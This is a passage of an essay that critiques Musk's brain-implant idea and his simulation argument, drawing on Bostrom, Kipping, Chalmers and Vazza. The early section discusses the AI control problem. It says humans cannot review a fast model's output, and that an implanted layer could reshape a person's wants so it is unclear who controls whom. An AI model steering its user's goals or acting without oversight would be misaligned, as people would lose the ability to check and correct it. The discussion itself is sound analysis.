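Musk used the comparison with cats to describe a gap in intelligence, but the brain implant he suggested would increase bandwidth. A much faster connection to its owner would let a cat report its hunger sooner, but wouldn't enable it to understand a mortgage.

Musk has an answer to the objections about the brain's speed. He wanted the digital layer to do some of the thinking, much as the cortex does for the limbic system, so the fast thinking would happen in the machine. The person and the layer together could then be as intelligent as any other AI. But if the AI does the thinking, the implant is much less important, because a person could have the same AI on a phone and lose only a little speed in talking to it.

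The harder problem is whose aims the layer would follow. People read about 240 words a minute, so they could check only about 5% of what a model writing 4,500 words a minute produces. Anyone who checked everything would slow the layer down to human speed and fall behind people who let theirs decide. To keep up, owners would have to let the layer make most decisions alone and trust it to pursue the right goals. So it seems that the control problem, which Musk expected the implant to solve, would have to be solved before anyone could safely install one.

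His comparison with the brain offers some hope. The cortex is more intelligent than the limbic system, but much of its effort goes into satisfying limbic drives for things such as food, company and safety. So a simple part of a mind can steer a more intelligent one. However, those two parts evolved together in one body and survive or die together. A company would train and update the digital layer, and perhaps charge a subscription for it, so the implant would have the same weakness as a rented AI agent. An implant that can also send signals into the brain might change what the person wants. The person and the digital layer would then agree perfectly, but their agreement would not show which of them was in control.

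Musk is still promoting brain implants. On December 31, 2025, he announced that Neuralink would start high-volume production in 2026 and make the surgery almost entirely automatic. But Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists only trials for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision loss, and none for healthy people who want to keep up with AI. Judging by his July forecast, Musk no longer seems to expect implants to keep humans in charge.

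## Does Musk's argument show that we live in a simulation?

Musk gave Topolsky what he called probably the strongest argument for our being in a simulation, then asked if it had a flaw. In the transcription by Vox's Ezra Klein, which Gizmodo carried in *We're Probably Living in a Video Game*, the argument has four steps:

1. Forty years ago, video games were Pong, "two rectangles and a dot". Now millions of people play together in photorealistic 3D worlds.
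2. If games improve at any rate at all, they will become indistinguishable from reality.
3. There will probably be billions of computers and set-top boxes that can run those games.
4. So the odds that we are in base reality, a world that isn't itself a simulation run inside another, are "one in billions".

The second step has the same flaw as his premise about AI, since games could improve forever and still level off short of reality. Musk tried to allow for a slowdown by imagining 10,000 years of progress at a thousandth of the 2016 rate, but that equals only ten years at the full rate. Ten years have now passed, and nobody mistakes a game for the real world. He could have said a million years instead, so this slip doesn't refute his argument.

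Musk also left out the arithmetic behind the fourth step. Suppose there is one base world and *N* simulated ones, and you think you are equally likely to be in any of them. Your chance of being in the base world is 1/(*N* + 1), or about one in a billion if *N* is a billion. But the games in the third step are in our future, and we can't be characters in games that nobody has made yet. Musk needs to assume that civilizations like ours usually go on to make such games, so that most people who see a world like ours are inside one.

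### Bostrom's three alternatives

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) called a civilization "posthuman" if it has most of the technology that physics allows, and used "ancestor-simulation" for a simulation that recreates the mental lives of everyone in a civilization's past. He argued that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilizations want to run ancestor-simulations, or almost all people with experiences like ours are in simulations.

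To see why, suppose that *H* people live in an average civilization before it becomes posthuman, and that each ancestor-simulation also contains *H* people. Let *p* be the share of civilizations that both become posthuman and run simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. For every *H* people in base reality there are then *pNH* simulated ones. The simulated share of all people is *pNH*/(*pNH* + *H*), and *H* cancels out:

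*f* = *pN*/(*pN* + 1)

If *N* is a billion and *p* is one in a thousand, *pN* is a million and *f* is 99.9999%. If *p* is instead one in a trillion, *pN* is a thousandth and *f* is about 0.1%. The two kinds of people are equally common when *p* is one in a billion.

Bostrom expected *N* to be enormous. He estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, though the numbers in his footnote multiply out to about 15 times as much. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so even at the corrected upper figure it could run a billion human histories in about four hours.

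The formula gives Musk's "one in billions" when *p* is 1, meaning that every civilization builds the simulations. Musk did consider that civilization might end first, but he left out Bostrom's second alternative, that capable civilizations choose not to run simulations. Bostrom thought this would require remarkable agreement, because a few exceptions could produce more simulated people than there are real ones. Nearly every advanced civilization would have to lose interest, or ban simulations because of the suffering in them and enforce the ban on everyone.

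### A realistic game may have nobody in it

In today's games, only the players are conscious, and they live in base reality, so even a billion consoles add no simulated minds. Musk's counting argument works only if the characters are conscious, but a game can look real without conscious characters. If designers can make convincing characters who feel nothing, they have a good moral reason to do so. Bostrom doubted that this was possible for characters who behave exactly like people, but if it is, a civilization could play billions of perfect games without adding to *p*.

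In his argument, Musk doesn't address whether a computer could be conscious. Bostrom assumed that it would be if it copied the brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on the electrical oscillations of living neurons, which a computer would only represent. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, points out in reply that the parts of a computer really affect one another, so they can have the same pattern of activity as the neurons. He thinks experience depends on that pattern, but he still considers the biological view a serious possibility.

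### Should we give every world an equal chance?

Bostrom defended the equal-credence step with an example from genetics. Suppose 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. Until you take a test, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. Similarly, he argued, if you knew what share of people like you were in simulations, your confidence that you are in one should equal that share.

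The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected in *Are You a Sim?* (2003) that Bostrom's principle is unclear, and that none of four ways of reading it supports the conclusion. One problem he raised is that if I see a wooden desk, the desk itself may be part of my evidence, and a simulated person has no wooden desk. On that view, the simulated person and I have different evidence even if our experiences are identical, so I needn't think I'm equally likely to be either.

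Chalmers replies with a drug case in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*. In it, a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, chosen at random, are now hallucinating normal surroundings. You seem to see a cat. Even if the cat is real, you should be only 50% confident that it is, because you can't tell which half you are in. One might accept this answer for the drug case but find some other cases harder.

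In a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr. Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth when its defenders create ten exact duplicates of him and tell him that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. By Bostrom's principle, he is ten times more likely to be a duplicate than the original, so he should not press it. Many philosophers think the original still has reason to believe he is the original. Chalmers therefore defends only a weaker principle, that we should treat the candidates as equally likely unless we have a special reason not to.

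### From one in billions to about a half

Even with equal credence, Musk gets his figure only by treating the simulations as certain to exist. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, criticizes him by name for this. Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, compares two hypotheses. If nobody ever creates simulated worlds with conscious people in them, we are certainly in base reality. If somebody does, our chance of being in base reality is 1/(*N* + 1). He gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, so the overall chance of base reality is:

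½ + ½ × 1/(*N* + 1)

With a billion simulations this comes to 50.00000005%, and no number of simulations can bring it below 50%.

Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* put the odds at "about 50–50" in its headline, but that figure comes almost entirely from Kipping's starting assumption. If your probability that such simulations exist is *q*, your probability of being in one is *qN*/(*N* + 1), which is practically *q* when *N* is large. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people divide their confidence roughly evenly among his three alternatives, which makes the chance that we are in a simulation about a third. Kipping combines the first two alternatives into one hypothesis and gets a half. The figures differ because of how the two men grouped the possibilities, not because of any evidence about simulations. Kipping calculates that if people ever started making such simulations,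 that evidence would raise the odds of our being in one to near certainty.

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers put the probability that we live in a simulation at "at least 25 percent or so". Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, considers that figure large enough to affect practical decisions, though he doesn't take the hypothesis seriously as a description of our own situation. Chalmers concludes that either there are "sim blockers" or we are probably in a simulation. A sim blocker is anything that would prevent simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated people. For example, conscious simulations might be impossible or take too much computing power, or civilizations might die out or decide against making them. To reach Musk's odds, you would have to put the chance that any sim blocker exists at no more than about one in a billion. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure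 about the nature of consciousness, let alone about what posthumans would choose to do.

### The objection from physics

Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, tried to rule out the hypothesis by calculating how much energy a simulation would need. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), he starts from the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region according to its surface area. He then multiplies that information by the minimum energy needed to process one bit. Simulating the visible universe in full detail would take about 10³⁰ times more energy than the universe contains. Just starting a simulation of the Earth alone would require converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy.

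His third case is an Earth simulated at lower resolution. Neutrinos from space pass through the whole planet and physicists detect some of them, so he reasons that the simulation must be detailed enough everywhere to track them. Storing the data would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But tracking the neutrinos takes roughly 10³¹ time steps per simulated second, and even a black hole used as a computer would need more than a million years to compute that one second.

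Bostrom wrote in 2003 that simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic details when somebody looked. They would have to produce a neutrino detector's reading, but not simulate the neutrino's journey. Edge and Brown (2026) made a similar reply in a published commentary, and Vazza (2026) responded online, "I stand by my take". He argues in his paper that many people share the world and do experiments on it, so simulators using these shortcuts would soon have to simulate the planet in detail anyway. That could be true, since faked results have to agree with one another for decades, but he doesn't calculate the resources needed to keep them consistent.

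The simulators may also live under different physics, in which case Vazza accepts that his limits wouldn't apply. He generated random universes in which six physical constants could vary enormously, and found combinations that would let a civilization run the coarse Earth in real time on about the power of a nuclear reactor. The simulation hypothesis therefore remains possible, but Musk's argument for it is weaker. Musk argued from Pong and set-top boxes, and progress in our games is little evidence of what people can build in a universe with other laws. Aaronson argues in *On whether we're living in a simulation* that if the simulators live in a larger universe than ours, they aren't our descendants, and we have no agreed starting probabilities for where we might be in a chain of simulations.

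Bostrom (2025) answers this objection to his own version of the argument in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. If we aren't in a simulation, we can trust our evidence about computers, which implies that at least one of his three alternatives is true. If we are in one, the third alternative is true. This answer doesn't establish the odds Musk gave.

The physicist Sean Carroll, whom Kipping discusses, noticed another tension in Musk's argument. Each simulated world has less computing power than the one running it, so the chain must end in worlds that can't simulate conscious people. Those bottom worlds would also be the most numerous. If Musk is right that we are almost certainly simulated, we are probably in one of them, and our games will never contain conscious people. Kipping replies that people at the bottom could still make impressive simulations and reason as Musk did. They would correctly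 conclude that they are simulated, but from the false premise that their own simulations will one day contain conscious people.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) makes a more sweeping objection, calling the hypothesis "logically impossible" because a complete theory of physics would include truths that no algorithm can reach. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) answers that this limits what we can prove, not what a computer can run. For example, any laptop can run Conway's Game of Life, a simple program in which cells on a grid live or die, even though no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

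### Should we hope that Musk is right?

Musk told the audience to hope they were in a simulation, because otherwise the world will end, The Independent (2016) reported. He reasoned that if people never build such simulations, the likely cause is a disaster that ends civilization first. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2003, writing that if we live in a simulation, humanity is less likely to go extinct before becoming posthuman. But he added that if simulators tend to shut simulations down before the people in them become posthuman, our best hope is that posthuman civilizations rarely run such simulations, a possibility Musk left out.

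Suppose each alternative has a probability of one third and, for simplicity, exactly one is true. Finding out that we are in base reality would raise the probability of the first, extinction, from a third to a half. That is bad news, but it leaves an equal chance that people survive and don't simulate their ancestors.

Finding out that we are in a simulation would show that at least one civilization lasted long enough to build the computer, but ours could still destroy itself. Its simulators could also shut it down, a danger that people in base reality don't face. A simulated civilization takes more computing power once it starts running simulations of its own, and Bostrom suggests that the simulators might then limit its computing or end it, though not necessarily the individuals in it. Simulators who wanted to study how civilizations fail might run thousands of doomed ones. Chalmers argues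 that life in a simulation can be roughly as good as life outside, in which case extinction would matter about as much there. Bostrom advises people who may be simulated to brush their teeth, get enough sleep and be kind.

Bostrom's FAQ also has an entry titled "What if one is Elon Musk?" A very prominent person might wonder about the billion-to-one odds of being that person. If simulators mostly simulate famous people in full and everyone else in less detail, the famous have an extra reason to suspect that they are in a simulation. Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning "murky", and somebody has to be famous in base reality too. His 2003 paper estimated that simulations of a single mind would have to outnumber full simulations by about 100 billion to one for most simulated people to be in the single-mind kind.

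Musk faced the question again at the Code Conference in Beverly Hills on 28 September 2021, a date given by Tesmanian's *2021 Code Conference Video* (2021). Swisher asked whether we are in a simulation, and he answered, "my heart says no and my brain says yes", according to The Verge's live blog. This answer leaves much more room for doubt than his earlier "one in billions".
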